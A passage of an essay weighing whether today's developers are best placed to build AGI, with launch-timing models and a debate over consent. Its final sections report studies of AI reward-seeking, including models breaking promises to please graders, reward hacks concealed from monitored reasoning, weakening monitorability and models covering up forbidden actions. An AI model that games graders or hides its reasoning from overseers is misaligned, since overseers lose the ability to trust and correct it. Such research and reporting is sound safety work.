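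Armies could take the lead in AI for a similar reason. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work out of civilian companies and into the military, with less openness and more interest in destructive uses. If that happened, the pause itself would have made the later builders worse, but a pause without the exemption might not have that effect.

### A pause that nobody ends

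In the cases discussed so far, a later generation does build AGI. wolajacy's deeper fear is that nobody ever will, and Bostrom describes how that could happen without anyone choosing it.

People often give far more weight to what is about to happen than to what will happen later. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water stands at the edge and puts it off for a minute, then for another. Officials who had set a date for launching AGI might likewise postpone the launch each time the date arrived.

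Delay can also repeat even when each person's preferences are consistent over time. Suppose that the officials in charge in 2030 are mostly healthy people of about fifty. They can expect to live for decades, so they would rather wait until 2050 for a safer AGI. By 2050 most of them have retired, and their replacements, also healthy and about fifty, prefer to wait until 2070. The old and the very ill have the strongest reasons to want AGI soon, but they never make the decision.

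Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, since somebody would eventually go ahead. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body that can set the date as it likes. This makes it hard for people who want a pause to choose what kind to support. If a leading company stops to do more safety testing, its pause ends when its rivals catch up. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would prevent rivals from catching up, but it would also leave nowhere for the work to continue. Bostrom adds that a ban is more likely to last if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

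If safety research had continued, though, the officials of 2050 would face a lower risk than those of 2030, and the risk would eventually be low enough for healthy fifty-year-olds to accept. The cycle keeps going only if safety research stalls, or if each new group demands a lower risk than the one before. The rule for ending a pause also matters. A pause that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe might never end, because nobody knows how to produce such a proof.

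Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, though she says she may be missing something. She compares people who fear it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again. If AGI is as good as its supporters believe, she writes, "you're probably not going to forget about it". So she is puzzled that people trust today's society so much more than tomorrow's.

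She is surely right that nobody would forget, but a society can remember a technology and still leave it alone for a long time. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, although reactor designs were never a secret. They eventually started again, and other countries had kept building in the meantime, so the example fits both Grace's view that stopping forever is unlikely and Bostrom's view that competition keeps a technology going.

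Grace's reply works best for people who mainly care whether humanity ever gets AGI. It works less well for people who hope AGI will save their own lives. They could object to a long pause even if they were certain it would end, because someone who is sixty may not live another thirty-four years.

But her point about trust applies to them too. If the people of 2060 know far more about AI than anyone does now and still decide to wait, they may be procrastinating like the swimmer, or they may have found a good reason to wait. Someone who builds AGI now to prevent them from waiting has to be confident that waiting would be a mistake.

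### Every generation could say the same

Suppose governments halt AI development, and in 2046 the head of an AI company asks them to let it resume. She says that her company is careful and its staff understand the dangers, but that the next generation will be less responsible and rivals are catching up. People could have said nearly all of this in 2026. Both warnings about the next generation can be right only if each generation is less responsible than the one before.

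Each generation might believe it is best placed to build AGI because people know their own good intentions and can only guess at those of their successors. Their interests also differ from those of later generations. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, supposes that the risk from deploying AGI falls by 10% a year, while humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AGI falls to about 1%. But most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and they are much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is. Someone with a 1% yearly risk of death who cares only about their own survival should launch when the risk from AGI is still about 9%. Binder concludes that such people will take bigger risks than is best for everyone.

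This would also be true of the officials of 2046. It gives whoever is in charge a motive to find reasons for going ahead, and the claim that their generation is best placed is a convenient one.

The claim may still be true, since opportunities do sometimes pass. It is more credible when the reason given for it applies to this decade in particular, such as that China may be able to make its own advanced chips by 2035. People in almost any period could have said that their successors might have worse values than they did. The claim is also more credible when the people who make it say in advance what would prove it wrong. For example, someone who says that AGI is safest while only a few companies can build it should stop saying that now is the best time if a dozen more companies catch up.

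The developers of 2026 provide a small test of this, because they are the successors that a three-year delay from 2023 would have produced. Hadshar and Lintz correctly expected more companies to be building strong models by now. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent openness about their training, and Anthropic's six-week delay, do not suggest that developers have become less careful.

By these standards, the fall in population is the best supported, because demographers can measure birth rates, but it comes too late to justify hurrying now. The investment boom is certainly particular to this decade, but earlier slumps in AI ended, so a slump after this boom might end too. China's rise could matter within twenty years, though for now the evidence for this rests on estimates that the people who made them expect to revise.

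### What gets better with time

Later builders would probably also start with more knowledge and wealth than today's developers have. Knowledge usually accumulates. Jones mentions an exception, the isolated people of Tasmania, who lost technology over thousands of years, but the economist who studied the case thought such losses mattered little for the world overall. Wealth tends to grow too, and income per person never falls even in the empty planet scenario. Richer people can afford more caution. Bostrom cites economists who found that societies spend a larger share of their income on staying alive as they get richer, because another year of life keeps its value while additional purchases matter less and less.

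People could also try to make their successors better at building AGI. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the arrival of superintelligence. A less exotic option would be to spend twenty years training many more safety researchers. Anyone who expects later builders to be worse has to assume that such efforts will fail or that nobody will make them.

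Institutions are less predictable. They can decay within a few years, and whether governments are becoming readier for AGI is a separate question that needs its own evidence. No one has a good measure of values either. In Forethought's table, both authors give 2045 the lowest chance of empowering people with good enough values, though Mia also writes that decision-makers will probably have somewhat better values later. The 2045 figures are low largely because both think China is more likely to be in the lead by then, and that power would end up in fewer hands if it were. Their pessimism about later builders is mostly about China, so there would be much less reason for it if China and the United States slowed down together.

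## How much risk is it worth taking to have AGI sooner?

Even if later developers would do just as well, waiting means that more people die of diseases a superintelligence might have cured. In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom calculated how large a risk of catastrophe people now alive should accept to avoid those deaths. In his simplest model, they should accept a risk of up to 97%.

He takes the person-affecting view, which means judging a choice by its effects on people who exist now. People who take the impersonal view also count those who might exist in future, so they consider extinction a far greater loss than the eight billion lives it ends. In one example below, the best wait is eight months for someone who counts only the living and 29 years for someone who also counts future people.

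### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without it, since people live to about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that death rate for good would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

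If *p* is the chance of failure, launching gives the average person an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 more years of life. This is more than 40 years whenever *p* is below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, people have a one in ten chance of living another 1,400 years, an average of 140.

This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it also made all 60 years twice as good, the limit would be 67%. Bostrom considers 1,400 cautious, because a superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing.

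### Waiting for a safer launch

Safety researchers can use a delay to lower the risk, so Bostrom next works out how long people should wait. If developers launch AGI in *t* years, the average person can expect to live

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The first term is the time a person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of *E* to zero gives the best time to launch:

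*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

- *t*\* is the best number of years to wait.
- *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch today.
- *g* is the rate of safety progress, the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes.
- *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) is the same rate in the form that continuous growth formulas need. If *g* is 10%, *r* is about 0.105.
- *m*₀ = 1/40 is the background hazard, here a person's yearly risk of death before AGI.
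- *m*₁ = 1/1,400 is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

| Risk today (*p*₀) | Safety progress (*g*) | Number in square brackets | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% a year | 1.07 | 8 months |
| 50% | 10% a year | 2.68 | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 1% a year | 0.72 | None |

If launching AGI carries a 20% risk of death and progress cuts that risk by 10% a year, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each would have had an 80% chance of surviving a launch, so their deaths lower the overall chance of survival by about 2 points. These effects almost cancel. Waiting eight months adds less than a year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years.

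If the risk starts at 50%, the same research removes about 5 percentage points in the first year, and deaths during that year offset only a little over 1 point of the gain. It is worth waiting 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen below 19% and life expectancy has risen from 700 years to about 910. But if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the first year's gain is half a point, which is too small to make up for the deaths. In that case it is best to launch at once, even though the launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

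Very fast progress also shortens the wait. If researchers halved a 50% risk every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years, because by then they would have removed most of the risk.

### When "alignment is unsolved, so hurry" is right

If safety research makes no progress, *r* is zero and the formula for *t*\* cannot be used, but the formula for *E* still applies. Life expectancy falls with every year of delay unless the risk is above 97%, in which case it is best never to launch. The argument "alignment is unsolved, so hurry" is therefore right in this case if the only goal is to maximise the years of life of people now alive.

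They stop being right once a year of research removes enough of the risk to make waiting worthwhile. The middle column below gives the rate of progress at which this happens in Bostrom's model.

| Risk today | Progress needed if 2.5% of people die each year | Progress needed if 1% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% a year | 16% a year |
| 20% | 9.2% a year | 3.6% a year |
| 50% | 2.3% a year | 0.9% a year |
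| 80% | 0.5% a year | 0.2% a year |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of eight billion people. His model assumes that 2.5% die each year, which would be 200 million. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of their risk of dying comes towards the end. The model spreads that risk evenly over the 40 years, so it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

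Replacing the 2.5% death rate with 1%, which allows for today's population getting older, lengthens the eight-month wait to between eight and nine years. In the example with a 50% risk and 1% progress, the answer changes from launching at once to waiting more than seven years. Someone who favors racing can still appeal to the case of no progress, where the death rate hardly affects the answer, but the model supports hurrying much less if safety research is making even modest progress.

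### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst off

Bostrom also tries other ways of valuing those 1,400 years. Each row of the next table adds an assumption to the row above, and every row still uses his 2.5% death rate.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | Highest acceptable risk with no progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now | 97% |
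| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years | 44% |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now | 72% |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 61% |

Discounting future years has the largest effect. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the life people would be risking, instead of 35 times as valuable, so they should accept much less risk.

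Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom uses a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics, which lengthens the waits again. He concludes that these refinements rarely justify very long delays. That is true of most rows, but the 97% figure does not hold under any of the refinements.

Giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. It would favour a later launch if a life were more or less complete at seventy, because the old would then gain little while the young could lose decades. Bostrom rejects the idea that life is complete by then, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most a month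 of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

### Counting future people

Bostrom became known partly for arguing for caution. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that preventing extinction is worth far more than speeding up technology. Barnett (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*: faster progress could at best save billions of lives, whereas extinction would prevent far more than 10²³ people from living.

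Almost any delay looks small compared with how long humanity could last. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting ten years late would lose a hundred-millionth of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, so it would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

Humanity is unlikely to survive for ten million years of waiting, however. Binder's model, described earlier, allows for this with a background hazard *h*, the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. A successful superintelligence ends that danger for good, and the goal is to maximise the chance that humanity gets there:

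*P*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. The best wait is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*]

With the same 20% risk and 10% progress as before, and *h* at 0.1% a year, the risk takes 29 years to fall to Binder's threshold of about 1%. Waiting that long raises humanity's overall chance of success from 80% to 96%.

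This formula is nearly the same as Bostrom's, with *h* in place of *m*₀. The answers differ because someone who counts only the living measures the harm of delay by the death rate, while someone who counts everyone uses the much smaller chance of extinction.

At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years. In Bostrom's first model, the delay would cut the life expectancy of people now alive from about 1,120 years to about 690. Supporters of the impersonal view have to accept that loss to gain the extra 16 percentage points of safety, while supporters of the person-affecting view have to accept a 19% chance of extinction to avoid the loss.

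### How large the other dangers are

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimates the background hazard by separating state risks from step risks. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them. Step risks come from a single event, such as the invention of a new technology. Superintelligence is a step risk, but an aligned one could remove the state risks.

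McAleese estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and guesses that each year of alignment research lowers this by one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he puts the total from state risks, which accumulate over time, at about 0.003% a year. By these estimates, a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If state risks were the only other dangers, he writes, humanity could wait a thousand years without much extra risk.

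Other new technologies make such a long wait unwise. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1% a year, so Binder's figure for *h* is about right if Ord's estimates are correct. McAleese considers building superintelligence first so that it can protect humanity from the other technologies, but that would leave less time for alignment research. He prefers to slow all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

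The best wait depends heavily on which figure is right. Again with a 20% risk and 10% progress, it is

- 62 years if the background hazard is 0.003% a year,
- 29 years if it is 0.1% a year,
- 8 years if it is 1% a year.

A person who wants to launch AGI within a year or two for the sake of future generations therefore needs to believe that the world is extremely dangerous without it, that the risk from AGI is already very low, or that safety research is making almost no progress.

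### No progress, and dangers that do not last

If research makes no progress (*r* = 0), the impersonal model favours hurrying even more strongly than Bostrom's does, because *P* is largest at *t* = 0 for any launch risk below 100%. A constant yearly danger, however small, would eventually kill everyone, so even a launch with a 99% chance of catastrophe gives better odds of survival than never launching.

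That result depends on the danger never ending. Humanity might get past it, for example by learning to detect and stop engineered pandemics. If the other dangers posed a total risk of 8% over the next century and then vanished, humanity would have a 92% chance of surviving without AGI. Launching AGI at a 20% risk would lower its chance of survival to 80%. People who expect progress against other dangers but not on alignment should then keep waiting, and perhaps never launch.

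It also depends on superintelligence ending the danger. If a successful launch removed half the danger, because countries with superintelligent AI could still go to war, the best wait in the main example would grow from 29 years to about 36. If it removed none, under the model there would be no reason to launch AGI at all.

A lasting danger also complicates the case for long delays. Harris, in *Summary*, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that reducing the risk of extinction matters less when the risk is high. If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every year forever, it can expect to last about another century, so preventing one catastrophe saves about a century of human life rather than a billion years. Anyone who justifies a delay by the vast future therefore has to expect that future to become safe eventually. Binder's model assumes that it will, because superintelligence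 ends the danger.

### What happens if later builders are worse

Both models assume that developers in 2055 would be as careful as developers now. Anyone who accepts the best-placed claim thinks they would be worse, and that difference is easy to add to the calculations.

If safety research still removes 10% of the risk each year, but developers and governments get worse and raise it by 5% a year, the risk falls by only 5.5% a year. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 20%, the best wait then drops from eight months to nothing, as supporters of racing would expect.

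In the impersonal model, the best wait rises from 29 years to about 43, because the risk still has to fall to a very low level before launching is worthwhile, and it now takes longer to get there. Worse successors favour an immediate launch only if they cancel almost all of the safety progress. In this example, they would have to raise the risk by more than 10% a year.

A sudden change differs from a slow decline. If an army were certain to take over AI development in 2035 and would double the risk, developers might do well to launch AGI in 2034. So the claim that the current generation is best placed gives people who care about future generations a reason to hurry only if safety research is nearly useless or a bad handover is close. The earlier worries about population and investment don't involve such a handover, but a rival taking the lead might.

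### Barnett's case against long delays

Matthew Barnett supports speeding up AI and thinks arguments about the far future give people little reason to slow down. Experts cannot even agree on what a housing policy will do over thirty years, he writes, and nobody would start a war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years.

He also disputes the comparison between AI and other causes of extinction. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without intelligent life, whereas an AI that did so could go on to build a civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for eight billion people, but AIs would still live the much larger number of future lives. He rejects the objection that only biological beings can be conscious.

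That leaves the effects on people alive today. Barnett argues that an AI capable enough to kill everyone could also cure diseases and end poverty. He would accept a year's delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime.

One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million deaths on average, and about 62 million people die each year. A year's delay therefore saves lives if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points, even on the generous assumption that AGI would have prevented every one of those yearly deaths. McAleese's guess of a one-point reduction per year is slightly above that threshold. But if the total risk is only 1%, removing all of it would justify a delay of at most about 15 months.

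Barnett believes the risk is very low and that a delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found, and that today's AI models already behave well in most conversations. But a lift failure kills only a few people, so engineers can improve the next lift, which nobody could do after a failure that killed everyone. One reader pointed out that learning from use seems to favour gradual progress over faster progress, since people need time to adapt to each new system.

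The replacement argument also has a gap. Another reader, Denkenberger, replied that a universe run by AIs is very unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one run by humans. It could be better or much worse, and over a vast future even a slight difference would outweigh everything that happens to people now. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover might only postpone humanity's loss of control, which would make the long-run difference small. Denkenberger said that would follow only if people were certain to lose control eventually, since even a tiny chance of keeping it would leave an enormous amount at stake.

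Barnett could repeat his point that nobody knows whether AIs would run the universe better or worse than humans would. But that uncertainty does not make the two futures equally good. It may be a reason to keep the choice open while people learn more about AI minds, because an AI takeover would be very hard to reverse.

### Living longer without AGI

Bostrom's models seem to give less reason to hurry if medicine can slow ageing without AGI. He gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so they might sensibly wait that long for a much safer launch. The wait would add as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

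Smaller improvements would matter too. If people had 200 years left on average instead of 40, the best wait with a 20% risk and 10% progress would grow from eight months to more than 15 years.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a weakness in a paper that varies so many other numbers. He thinks one is more plausible if AGI is decades away. He also doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. The same delays would slow the benefits of AGI. If a successful launch took ten years to produce and distribute its cures, launching a year sooner would not help someone with five years to live.

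### Whether one generation may take the risk

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a successful superintelligence could extend life enormously. But in *Full speed ahead!* he objects that Bostrom's models leave out people who do not yet exist, as well as much of what living people want, since many care about their descendants or the survival of humanity. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

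In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral outlook, so its implications are worth working out. He also discusses people's concern for others, but only for others alive today. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He thinks these preferences might roughly cancel out.

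A small concern for future generations would change his answers considerably. One reader proposed that people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. A person could therefore prefer a delay of a decade without accepting the full argument of *Astronomical Waste*.

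The person-affecting view has serious philosophical defences. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer proposes that an act is wrong only if some particular person could object to it out of self-interest. A drowning stranger could object if you failed to rescue them, but a happy person you never created could not, because there is no such person. By this test, an AI catastrophe would wrong only the people it killed.

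Even so, it would wrong an enormous number of people, including many whom Bostrom's models do not count. About 130 million children are born every year, so if developers launch AGI in 2036, more than a billion of the people they put at risk will have been born since 2026. These children will exist whether the launch succeeds or fails, and nobody can ask them now whether they accept the risk.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the situation with a family in a taxi at a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but they might accept if one of them were having a heart attack, and the benefits of getting AGI sooner might also be far greater than five minutes saved. Unlike AI developers, though, the driver asks before taking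 the risk. Häggström thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban.

Bostrom answers that the patient in his surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the odds can help whoever decides. Häggström considers it evasive of Bostrom to draw no policy conclusions from the models, and worries that policymakers will take the calculations as advice to hurry.

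Consent also matters to people who want AGI soon. An 80-year-old woman who would accept a 20% risk for a chance of a cure has not agreed to wait 29 years, and a worldwide ban would take that choice from her. She could choose a risky operation without imposing it on her neighbour, but AGI would be built for everyone or for nobody, so any decision imposes a risk on people who would have chosen otherwise.

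A majority vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies, but it would still exclude children and everyone born later. One of Bostrom's critics asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned as his models do. Counting only the interests of people alive in 1900, a 90% risk of extinction would have been worth taking for a chance at very long lives, even though extinction would have meant that nobody alive today was ever born to object. Even the best surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, and being best placed to build AGI likewise does not give the current generation the consent of the people it would put at risk.

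## Do today's developers know how to build AGI safely?

Even if everyone gave today's AI developers permission to build AGI, they would still need to know how to build it safely. People who trust these developers mostly point to their intentions, noting that they admit AI is dangerous, fund safety research and have occasionally delayed a model. But to be best placed to build AGI, developers also need methods for making AI systems behave as they intend.

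Suppose AGI turns out well only if its builder wants the right things and has methods that work. Suppose also that a careful company has a 90% chance of wanting the right things, and a careless one 50%. If the methods work 80% of the time, the careful company has a 72% chance of success and the careless one 40%, so it matters a great deal which company builds AGI. If the methods work only 5% of the time, the chances are 4.5% and 2.5%, and either company will almost certainly fail.

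### Yudkowsky and Soares on the "good guys"

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, think the methods hardly work at all. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, they reject the suggestion that well-meaning developers should race to stay in the lead, arguing that present techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. People normally solve such problems by trial and error, but an error with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. They also think a kind developer's AI would be no kinder than anyone else's, since "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

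They compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. Physicists understood in theory how that reactor worked, and the operators had careful safety manuals, which they neglected. Nobody could write such a manual for AI, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough.

If they are right, today's developers could still be better than their successors, but that would make almost no difference. I think this argument has one gap.

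Good intentions also affect whether a developer launches at all. A company that cares about the result and knows its methods work 5% of the time can choose not to launch, as long as competition doesn't force it to continue.

### Why others are more hopeful

Optimists dispute the premise that present techniques fail to give AI its operators' goals. They start from a difference between language models and earlier designs. In one experiment with an older kind of system, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead. The agent had no representation of what its designers wanted. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, including much about honesty, promises and harm, before they reward it for anything. They can then describe the behaviour they want in words, and the model can interpret these descriptions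 fairly well.

Optimists also expect each model to help align the next. The closest thing to a working example comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into English. One copy of the model describes the numbers in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt numbers accurate, so a description that omits something important scores badly.

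Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also had AI agents use the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

Here AI does help with safety work, but only by finding faults, which developers still have to fix. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a description can sound plausible but be wrong. For that reason, the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

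The newest models may behave better too. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, developers have learned something about training, but it is harder to know what that training taught the models.

### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it is doing.

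Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish seeking reward from following the developer's values. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a capable model might have recognised a test if the information had been in the task instructions.

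Each copy then had to choose, during a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. The researchers tested an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3, from a training run for capability that included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
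| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each copy believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted, so a model that followed its developers would have shown the reverse pattern. The late snapshot followed the grader, sometimes after acknowledging the conflict in its written reasoning.

The same tendency appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly chose what the grader preferred as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the researchers left out the grader and set users' preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership, so training seems to have made it more sensitive to graders in particular. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to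 86 percentage points.

These results support the optimists' view that models can learn what people want, since the late snapshot could often identify what its developers wanted. But more training widened the gap between identifying what they wanted and acting on it.

The o3 snapshots had no safety training, unlike the models companies release, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would be enough, because a model could pass it by correctly guessing what the safety graders want. Recent models cheat less, which could mean they have become more honest or just better at guessing what testers look for. Users benefit either way, but only honesty would still protect people from an AGI whose work nobody could grade.

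### Watching models instead

A developer who is unsure what a model has learned can still watch what it does. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI can read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the model keeps writing down what it plans to do.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, contains a warning about how easily developers can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, penalties for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) also reached the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2%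 to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the frequency of mentions of cheating would have thought the problem was shrinking.

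Google had applied the penalty to the reasoning by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers normally become more competent by learning from mistakes like this, and others can now avoid it. The episode also shows how a penalty that sensible people might choose can make a model harder to supervise.

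Oversight is getting harder even without such mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how monitorability might erode. By December the institute had test results to compare with that forecast. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's summary of the work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that alignment is not solved.

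The companies report similar changes. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites both findings as reasons to look inside models directly, which is the aim of a field called interpretability. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text. Lindsey's team considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

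The same update describes a change that is relevant to the Chernobyl comparison. For years the team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, which is roughly the knowledge that Yudkowsky and Soares say a safety manual would need. The team now focuses more on work that should help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

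Lindsey has good reasons for the change. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. But the change means that two leading teams are putting less effort into a full theory when their employers may be a year or two from AGI. Partial tools might be enough, as they have been in much of engineering, but engineers usually find that out by letting some things fail.

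### What insiders said in September

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

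Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the translation tool described above, responded that Coxon was right about how seriously people in the field take the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clear they were on track to solve it.

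Coxon's complaint is mainly about conduct, and a defender of Anthropic could dispute it. Hubinger's statement is more damaging to the claim that the current generation is best placed to build AGI, because he grants the company's good intentions and still says it lacks a plan. His 10% estimate is a personal judgement, but not an unusual one. Smith mentions a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was 5–10% and the average was 15–20%. Whether Anthropic has a plan is easier to judge than the size of the risk, and Hubinger is in a good position to know because he works on alignment there.

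Cheng noticed in the autumn that Anthropic's public list of high-priority safety goals had no goal for alignment. Anthropic plainly does alignment research, so the reason may just be that it is hard to set a target date for solving a problem when nobody knows the steps.

### Does another year of work buy safety?

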